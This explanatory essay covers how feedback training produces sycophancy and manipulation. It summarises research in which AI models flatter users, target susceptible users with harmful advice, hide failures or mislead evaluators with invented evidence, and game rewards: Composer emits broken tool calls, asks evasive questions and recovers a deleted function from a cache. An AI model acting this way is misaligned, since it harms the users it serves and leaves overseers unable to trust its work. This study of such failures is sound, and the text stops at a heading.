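A reward gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. If the model had started out agreeing 50% of the time and β were 1, training would have raised that to 62%, matching the raters. With a β below 1, training exaggerates their preference.

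Real answers of each kind vary in score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the effect of training in this more general case. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let p be the starting share of agreement, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(reward/β) over agreeing and correcting answers. Then

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

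where Z = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀. In the example, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 1 if corrections score 0, so the change is 0.21 × 6.39/2.92, or 46 percentage points.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the model is already nearly certain what to do. With the same reward gap and β, a model that starts by agreeing 1% of the time ends up agreeing 7% of the time. Good knowledge before feedback training therefore gives some protection against learning to agree with users.

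When training is weak, meaning that β is large, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing answers score higher or lower on average than corrections. When training is strong, rare high scores can reverse this. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so with β at 2 the share of agreement rises from 30% to 34%. With β at 0.25 it falls to about 0.1%, because training strongly favors the few corrections that score 3. Similarly, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can make agreement rise even when corrections score higher on average.

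Shapira and colleagues also trace the mean gap back to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices, the gap is the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correction. This average can be negative even if agreeing answers win most comparisons. For example, suppose nine agreeing answers in ten beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so weak training would slightly reduce agreement.

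To see how often the gap favours agreement in practice, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts, and this share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes. They used different instructions to generate the two sets, so some of the gap may reflect style, such as a more encouraging tone.

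The gap predicted the effect of best-of-N selection, which keeps the answer that the reward model scores highest out of N, as in Chai's app. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the gap favoured it and less common on the others. A separate model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its starting version, although the measured rewards favoured correction on most prompts. One possible reason is that training changes a model most on prompts where it sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects, and those may be the prompts where agreement scores higher.

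Sharma and colleagues found that selecting answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased others.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty is β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the worked example the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the lead and keeps agreement at 30%. They prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the policy trained with this penalty is the closest to the one ordinary training would produce. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what the model gained from feedback.

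The proof assumes that training reaches the ideal optimum and that engineers can tell which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. Engineers can feasibly do this for arithmetic, but it is much harder for a quarrel they know from only one side. A model could also learn to endorse a belief in ways that the agreement detector misses. A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using one penalty for all prompts, which prevents an increase in sycophancy only on average. They did not test the correction, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

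They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because that rater shares any misconception in the prompt. Whether one person should do both is an open question.

### Noise and bias

Random errors in ratings are much less serious than a shared preference for flattery. Suppose every rater prefers the candid answer, but one click in five is a mistake. The mistakes shrink the candid answer's lead, but it still wins 80% of the votes, and more votes make that lead clearer.

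If 55% of raters prefer the flattering answer, the candid answer has about a one in seven chance of being ahead by luck after 100 votes, and almost no chance after 10,000. More data therefore makes the company more confident in the wrong ranking. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, which assumes unlimited comparisons, agreeable answers still lead.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured jargon and vague statements far more than people did, but favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did. Better modelling could correct the excess preference for jargon and vagueness, but the preference for agreeable answers accurately reflects the raters' own. Replacing human raters with language models may strengthen that preference, since the language models favoured agreeable answers more than people did.

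The instructions given to such a judge can also affect sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges whose grading rules either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy, which they chose as likely to encourage sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, rules that emphasised these values produced 3 percentage points more undeserved agreement than rules that played them down. Emphasising randomly chosen values increased undeserved agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

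### Over-optimisation

Errors in a reward model can also make answers worse when training optimises too strongly for its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its scores, then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

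For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed

gold score = d(a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. More comparisons raised the peak and reduced the later decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model.

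Gao and colleagues show that if the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly but never fall. The observed fall therefore requires either more extreme noise or systematic errors that training can exploit.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much training a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as

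√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. So K should grow with log M. If it is smaller, the company wastes data, and if it is larger, the model starts to exploit errors. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well. It also held when random noise had flipped 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser and theory predicts that noisy labels require more data.

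Returns from more data diminish quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by about 1. If the law held far beyond the tested range, another gain of the same size would take more than a billion comparisons. Few companies could pay annotators for that many, which is an argument for user feedback.

Both sets of experiments, however, use the gold model's scores as the truth. With real raters, the peak of the curve is only the point where they like the answers best, so stopping there does not prevent flattery like that of GPT-4o in April 2025. A model also doesn't have to learn which users are easiest to manipulate, because an average preference for agreement is enough to produce flattery.

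### Sycophancy before feedback training

Most sycophancy may begin before models are trained on feedback. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were at least 92% as high as they were after later training on preferences. The preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

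The imitation stage had a much larger effect on one measure, raising scores from 41–53% to about 75–84%. This measure counts emotional validation and indirect advice as sycophantic, so some of the increase may be ordinary politeness. Yang and colleagues place more of the responsibility on developers, who choose the example answers. But their models learned from published preference datasets, so the results don't show what happens when a company trains on ratings from its own users.

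In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain why earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy originates. They compared 13 versions of openly available models on multiple-choice questions. Even models without assistant training shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But these models mostly kept their answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with assistant training changed its answer more often than its counterpart without that training, including on answers it had held firmly.

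This tendency to give way was already present after the imitation stage. Training on preferences then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family of models and increased it in the OLMo 2 family, so the effect of feedback depends on the data and method.

Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. They pointed out that training with a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but it remained.

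Biased feedback can add to the sycophancy a model already has from earlier training. In the worked example, the model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time after the earlier stages, and the biased reward raises this to 76%. Removing the bias, or adding Shapira and colleagues' penalty, would leave the rate at 30%. To lower it further, developers would need better example answers or a reward that favours correcting the user.

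## Simulated users: training that learns to manipulate

In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user feedback could teach a model not only general flattery but also to recognise the few users who reward harmful answers and give such answers only to them. Language models played the users, and the assistant learned to target susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of the total. Later studies with the same or similar designs have had more mixed results.

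### Four settings and a simulated thumbs-up

The experiment simulates a company that repeatedly releases an assistant, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and retrains the assistant on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Language models were bad at giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, so the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on these labels, ran new conversations with it, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

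| Setting | Situation | What the trained model did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | A user is tempted by a habit such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encouraged the habit and left out its consequences |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claimed success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Risky acts | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Played down the dangers, so more users went ahead |
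| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agreed, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more tickets. The trained model called the plan "clever" and gave advice on hiding it from colleagues. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. Some learned behaviour carried over to other settings. For example, a model trained only on risky acts also lied about bookings.

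### Why targeting pays

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behavior. That is plausible for bookings, because no user can see the failed request, but many people in a therapy conversation would rate a hard truth higher than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into a susceptible group, which they call "gameable", and an ordinary group that rewarded proper advice. The assistant also received notes on each user, like those a chatbot's memory might hold. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and ordinary users as independent.

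When 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to encourage those users' bad habits and to advise the others properly. To see why, suppose ordinary users reward a proper answer with 0.8 and a harmful one with 0.2, while susceptible users reward a proper answer with 0.3 and a harmful one with 0.9. A model that can tell the two groups apart then gets the most reward by giving harmful answers only to the susceptible users.

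| Policy | Ordinary users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always proper | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.790 |
| Always harmful | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.214 |
| Targeted | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

Targeting raises the average rating by only 0.012, so a company watching that average would probably not notice. But in a conversation with a susceptible user, the harmful answer earns 0.6 more, and training rewards the model for each conversation separately.

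Training on only the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations also gives a small group extra influence. A round of 160 conversations would include about three susceptible users. Their conversations rank among the ten best if they receive harmful answers, which they rate 0.9, and among the ten worst if they receive proper answers, which they rate 0.3. When ordinary users mostly get proper answers, this 2% of users supplies about 15% of the training examples.

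Targeting also requires the model to recognise susceptible users. With the invented rewards, a harmful answer raises the expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. When 2% of users are susceptible, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to raise the probability above one half. The notes about gullibility met this threshold, but clues from real users may be much weaker.

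Williams and colleagues also tested other clues to susceptibility, with half of the users susceptible. When both groups began with identical messages, the model could tell them apart only from what they wrote later. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with ordinary users. Under the invented rewards, a model with these rates of harmful answers would average 0.715, compared with 0.55 for always answering properly. If only 2% of users were susceptible, it would average 0.681, compared with 0.790 for always answering properly, so training should discourage this behavior.

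The model also learned to target susceptible users from a clear clue unrelated to gullibility. In this version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned faster than with the original notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first.

### Two remedies

The first remedy added conventional safety examples to every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they reduced the harm only slightly, probably because a model can learn to refuse a stranger's dangerous request and still encourage a gullible gambler when the two prompts look different. The safety examples did improve the model's scores on public tests, which could have convinced a company that the remedy had worked.

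The second remedy was to filter out conversations that GPT-4o-mini flagged as harmful before training. Williams and colleagues tried filtering with a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, filtering changed the kind of deception. The judge could see the failed bookings and was instructed to treat hiding errors from the user as deceptive. The model stopped lying about success and instead discouraged users from booking, for example by questioning a trip to New York in bad weather. A filter can select for such behaviour by catching lies more reliably than hints. Suppose 100 highly rated conversations contain a lie and 20 contain a discouraging hint, and the judge catches 98% of the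 lies but only 30% of the hints. Two lies and 14 hints remain, so the share of hints among the deceptive examples rises from a sixth to seven-eighths.

In the therapy and politics conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still became harmful. It learned from borderline conversations and then behaved more harmfully than it had in them. Among the answers that passed the judge, users gave the highest ratings to the most encouraging ones. Discarding a worse answer also doesn't train the model to avoid it.

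### Why standard tests missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models for toxic language and for sycophancy, using two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues' study. In one, the model answers quiz questions that come with the user's own guess. In the other, it comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution that the user claims to like or to have written. Scores often hardly changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users, and did not change at all for the model trained with 2% susceptible users.

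These tests contain no failed bookings and no users like the gullible ones from training. When asked in general whether recommending substance use is ever excusable, a targeting model answered that it never is. Yet the same model told a methamphetamine user to take "a small hit" to get through the week when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot. It urged him not to relapse when the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

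A judge model detected open encouragement in conversations from the training settings but often missed subtle steering. Normally, only the company that trained the model would have those conversations, so outside testers would have to guess which users to imitate.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a more direct test of the harm. People in the United States, Britain and India talked to a model about public policy, finance or health, and some of their decisions had real stakes. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and whether participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. Such a test could still miss a model that manipulates only a rare kind of user, unless the participants include such users and the model can recognise them.

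### Changing what the user wants

In all these settings, the reward depends on a person whom the model can influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when that influence changes the person's preferences. In its example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would rate the first one he sees at −100. Seeing it converts him, and he rates each later one at +100. Showing him conspiracy theories earns a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three, while doing nothing earns 0. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings over three or more steps will therefore convert him, although he did not want this beforehand.

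Training on immediate reactions alone would remove that incentive but create others. Clickbait, for instance, pleases people at first but loses their trust later, so only a system trained over a longer time span has an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time span reliably prevents harmful influence.

They also compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and find fault with all of them. If the user's final preferences count, the model is allowed to influence him in any way he ends up approving of. If his first preferences count, a therapy chatbot might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. A stricter rule permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person would like at least as much as having no AI system, which in Bob's case means the system can only do nothing.

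Williams and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about lasting changes of this kind. Their conversations had one or two turns, and the therapy users' standards stayed fixed. The model learned to satisfy users who already rated harmful responses highly. The researchers call this feedback gaming, to distinguish it from changing how a person judges. They tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to show whether longer influence would be worse.

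### Hiding what the user would dislike

A model can also gain approval by controlling what a person sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that ChatGPT users rate answers without seeing the web pages the model read. Its main example is an assistant that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log.

Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to fix, and no attempt 0. If the log is empty, she can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt. If she thinks the two are equally likely, an empty log looks worth −3 to her, so she prefers it to a visible failure. Her ratings will favour hiding failures unless she is at least 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

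Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant appears to have done better than it has. The opposite fault, overjustification, is spending effort to prove that it did well. For example, the assistant might produce a long log that the user doesn't want, because she would otherwise suspect it of skipping a step. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, training towards a policy that looks best but isn't must produce at least one of these faults, relative to a policy that is best but doesn't look it.

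A company could try to correct for what raters can't see. A learning method that knew exactly what the rater saw and believed found the best policy in three of four small simulated cases, once by luck. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify what the rater wanted, and collecting more ratings would not have helped.

People can also miss visible faults if they have too little time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with real evaluators. The researchers fitted one of their reward models to users' votes from Chatbot Arena and used it to train a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and earned a bonus for judging correctly. Their approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points after training, but the model's accuracy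 barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model defended its mistakes with selective or invented evidence.

In a programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs roughly this way. Evaluators had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with almost no gain in correctness, and the programs became harder to read. No one designed either reward to encourage deception. An ordinary user with more time, or one who depends on the program working, might find more of the errors, but perhaps only after giving the program a thumbs-up.

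### Whether the simulation can be trusted

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their experiment are unrealistic. The booking tool fails every time, and in the risky-acts setting, simulated users who do something harmful have a good experience and rate the assistant more highly. They reply that the results matter if even a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, since the model can learn to target that minority. Repeatedly releasing such a model to real people would be costly and might be unethical. They also cite Wen and colleagues' experiment and argue that paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about them.

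This reply makes it plausible that susceptible users exist, but not that a company's data would be clear enough for a model to find them. The simulated users rated every reply, and their notes separated the two groups almost perfectly. Nie and colleagues found that real users at Meta often skipped the thumbs-up button after a clarifying question and, as with hearts, pressed it at the end of a conversation. Reward models could also score well by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the reply. Data this messy might make it harder for a model to learn to target susceptible users.

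El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, provide some evidence that gains with simulated people carry over to real ones. They trained two models, including Qwen3-8B, on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Misleading or harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, though often from a low base. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with one training method. In a separate test, real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But misrepresentation in that model's pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of its advantage probably came from better salesmanship.

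Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained a model on simulated therapy conversations in which some "biased" users wanted approval for harmful behaviour. They used KTO, the same algorithm as Williams and colleagues. On a separate test, the model was deceptive in 27.9% of cases after training with no biased users, 31.1% with 10% biased users and 30.2% with 20%. Such a small and uneven increase is weak evidence that the harm spreads to other situations.

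The closest follow-up found that the result depends on the model and the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models from 2023 and 2024 on three of the original settings, with half of the users susceptible. They measured targeting as how much more harmful each model was to susceptible users than to the others. Larger models targeted users less in therapy talk (rank correlation of −0.84 between size and targeting) but more in the risky-acts and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72).

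To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues made the risky-acts setting more like therapy talk. They told the model that it was a therapist, stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the groups. The correlation then moved close to that in therapy talk. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting an approval-seeking tone.

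The training method also differed. Williams and colleagues selected the extremes from many conversations, so one unusual harmful answer could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same prompt, so a model could learn only from behaviour it already produced fairly often. Earlier safety training therefore gave some protection by making harmful answers rare. Two 7-billion-parameter models without that training targeted therapy users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. Models could also get high ratings without causing harm, since asking the user questions raised the reward in therapy talk and risky acts.

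Most of the seven safety tests that Eshuijs and colleagues compared did not predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy test did predict this in the risky-acts setting, where models with better scores before training showed much less targeting afterward, but not in therapy talk. Their models had at most 14 billion parameters and Williams and colleagues' had at most 27 billion, so neither study shows how the much larger models of 2026 would respond to such training.

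Training on simulated people can also make a chatbot safer if their approval isn't the reward. *TherapyGym* (2026) trained a therapy chatbot on conversations with simulated patients but rewarded it for clinical skill and safety, as scored by judge models. Human raters found that its skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 and its safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The patients could still influence the conversation, but pleasing them raised the reward only if the judges also considered it good therapy.

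## Cursor: accepted code as a reward

A programmer who accepts code has to work with it afterwards, so her acceptance is probably better evidence of its quality than a heart or a thumbs-up. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains on this kind of evidence. It started with Tab, which suggests the next change as a programmer types, and by March 2026 it had extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired the company. The product became Grok Build at the end of November, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

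### When Tab should stay silent

Cursor's Tab model runs more than 400 million times a day, whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Often nobody could guess what she will do next, and a wrong suggestion interrupts her, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

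0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which beats silence only when p is above 25%. The actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

With these numbers, one useful suggestion makes up for three interruptions. Cursor chose this ratio, and a programmer who values her concentration more would want a higher threshold.

After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came from interrupting programmers less often. For example, if programmers had hypothetically accepted 30% of suggestions before the training, 1,000 suggestions would have led to 300 acceptances and 700 rejections. After the training, Tab would have made 790 suggestions instead, with 303 acceptances and 487 rejections.

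Someone also has to define a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open imitation of the method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or edits something else. This rule also counts a suggestion as rejected when the programmer spends eleven seconds checking it and then accepts it.

### Why the data must be fresh

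Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they brought a high reward and less likely if they brought a low one. To find the direction in which to change the model, it averages

reward × gradient of log(probability of the action)

over the actions taken. The average is correct only if those actions came from the model that is now in training. Engineers call such data on-policy.

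Suppose Tab offers long suggestions in 5% of cases, all of them easy, and programmers usually accept. An update raises the share to 15%, which includes harder cases where programmers often refuse. A second update based on the old data, in which programmers usually accepted long suggestions, might raise the share to 30%. Only data from the updated model would show that long suggestions had stopped helping. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users before it computes the next change. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours.

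### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions, where Cursor can closely reproduce the computer but not the user. Simulated users, like those in Williams and colleagues' experiments, would introduce errors of their own. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a further stage of training on real users' sessions.

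Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs tests on the result, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version, as often as every five hours.

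Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said on Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that at this stage Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced. He explained that Cursor can't build a model from scratch this way, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give feedback. He declined to give details of the reward.

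Live training needs large batches because each task gets only one attempt. In simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and engineers can compare the attempts. If 90% succeed, a failure is much more informative than another success. A single success in live use could reflect good work or an easy task, and only an average over many sessions separates the two. For the gap between success rates of 50% and 51% to equal two standard errors, a company needs about 20,000 sessions with each version of the model.

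Fast releases let Cursor replace a bad version within hours, but they leave little time for people to examine each one. Small losses could also accumulate. If the tests compared each version only with its predecessor and allowed a drop of 0.2 points each time, five releases a day could lower the score by 7 points in a week. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

### What the A/B test measured

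Jackson and colleagues report three results from A/B tests of an improved Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small. If they are relative, a rate of 80% of edits kept would rise to about 82%, and a rate of 10% dissatisfied follow-ups would fall to 9.7%. Jackson and colleagues give neither the starting rates nor the margins of error. The shorter wait could explain part of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups, since people may be more patient with a mistake that took ten seconds than with one that took a minute.

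Composer's reward depends partly on its edits, so the first measure is probably close to what training was increasing. OpenAI's launch test in April 2025 had the same weakness. Still, whether a programmer keeps code is a more demanding measure than whether someone liked an answer, because broken code soon causes problems for the programmer who keeps it.

### Broken tool calls

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. A call with the wrong format is invalid and fails. Cursor originally removed examples with invalid calls from the training data, and the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

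Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1 and a task has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a broken call.

Training could teach a behaviour even though it never used examples of it. Each failed attempt makes attempting less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, at least one other action must become more likely. Broken calls could gain some of that probability because training never penalized them.

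Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. With a reward of −0.5, a broken call would still have a higher expected reward than a real attempt on any task with less than a 25% chance of success. With a reward of −1, the same as for a failed attempt, a real attempt has the higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of success.

### Questions in place of edits

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. With the same invented rewards, an edit that succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1 and a question has a reward of 0, so asking has the higher expected reward when p is below 1/2.

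Some of those questions were surely useful. If a user asks for "a faster search" and the project has three search functions, a good programmer would ask which one. But useful and evasive questions received the same reward. Jackson and colleagues write that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive never reversed, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward to stabilise the rate, but don't describe the new formula.

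A flat penalty of 0.1 per question would only lower the threshold below which the model asks, from a 50% chance of success to 45%. Crediting a question with the result of the later edit, which amounts to training on the return for the whole task, would work better, provided that the user answers. Suppose an immediate edit has a 40% chance of success and so earns −0.2. A useful question raises the chance to 70%, and the later edit earns 0.4, or 0.3 after the penalty. An evasive question leaves the chance at 40% and earns −0.3 in total, which is worse than editing immediately.

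Evasive questions could even have improved the main figure in the A/B test, the share of edits that users keep. Suppose 70 of 100 tasks are easy and 30 are hard, and users keep 90% of the edits on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. If Composer edits every time, users keep 75 of 100 edits. If it asks a question on every hard task and the user gives up, they keep 63 of 70. The share rises from 75% to 90%, but users end up with 12 fewer useful edits. Cursor needs to track the number of edits as well as the share that users keep, and its monitoring did so.

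### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain a mistake. But they argue cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to finish their work and are "less forgiving". If the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

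That argument depends on the point in dispute, whether the reward fully captures what users want. Such a reward could not be hacked, and both of Composer's hacks arose because its reward missed part of what users want. Engineers also could not have detected the hacks from the higher reward. They detected the evasive questions because they were separately tracking the rate of editing. The broken calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the training data did not reflect that annoyance.

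Cursor's monitoring has also caught plenty of cheating in simulation, where there are no real users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model writing long trains of thought into code comments, or giving up every tool except the terminal. In simulated tasks for Composer 2.5, the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and Cursor found this with automated monitoring tools.

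One version of the argument is sound. Real users do things that no simulation would include, such as abandoning a session, complaining or rewriting the code themselves. Each gives engineers another measure to compare with the reward, and a hack that raises the reward will often disturb one of these measures. But engineers have to choose and monitor them, and a programmer can lose an afternoon to a failed attempt that would have wasted only computing time in a simulation.

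### What users miss within an hour

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In that time a programmer will notice a program that doesn't start, a button that does nothing, or a change to the wrong file. Few signals are better than user feedback for catching faults like these, because the programmer knows what she asked for and can see whether she got it.

Many serious faults take longer to appear. A login page may work perfectly and still let an attacker in. Code may fail only on the last day of a leap year, or slow down when a thousand people use it at once. Suppose Composer can write the login page quickly, with a hidden flaw, or carefully, with an extra setting that the user has to configure. Users keep the quick version 95% of the time and the careful one 90%, because some find the setting a nuisance. If the reward is +1 when users keep the code and −1 when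 they remove it, the quick version averages 0.9 and the careful one 0.8. Training therefore favours the flawed version, and a break-in months later doesn't change the reward.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had ten minutes to run each program and still missed many errors of a more ordinary kind. Programmers who let an agent write most of their code may check it less than those evaluators did.

Code can also stay because removing it is tedious. A programmer who dislikes a 300-line change may keep it if rewriting it would take all afternoon, and she is even less likely to undo a change spread over twelve files. Rewarding code that stays could therefore favour code that is hard to remove. Nobody has reported this in Composer, and Cursor has some protection against it because its simulated training also rewards coding style and one of its tests measures code quality.

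Separate tools can look for the failures that take longer to appear. *Bots for the last mile* (Lalkaka, 2026) introduces two from Cursor, one that searches a codebase for security problems and another that monitors a change after release and flags anything it has made worse. A company could use these findings as late penalties, but it would have to trace each fault to the edit that caused it, and that edit may have come from a model version replaced months earlier.

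Slow irritation is even harder to trace. The programmer Changkun was a happy Cursor user for a long time, then drifted back to an ordinary editor over several months without deliberately deciding to, partly because the completions had become too aggressive. Each unwanted suggestion would have slightly reduced Tab's reward, but the reward has no term for a customer who leaves. A user who leaves also stops rejecting suggestions, so the model learns from the users who didn't mind them.

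Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work. The feedback would also be harder to learn from. In *Scaling up Continual Learning*, Malde (2026), who helped train models at the rival coding tool Windsurf, compares a single reward to an essay returned with only the mark 87/100, where the student learns how good the essay was but not which paragraph to fix.

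### What Cursor does with thumbs

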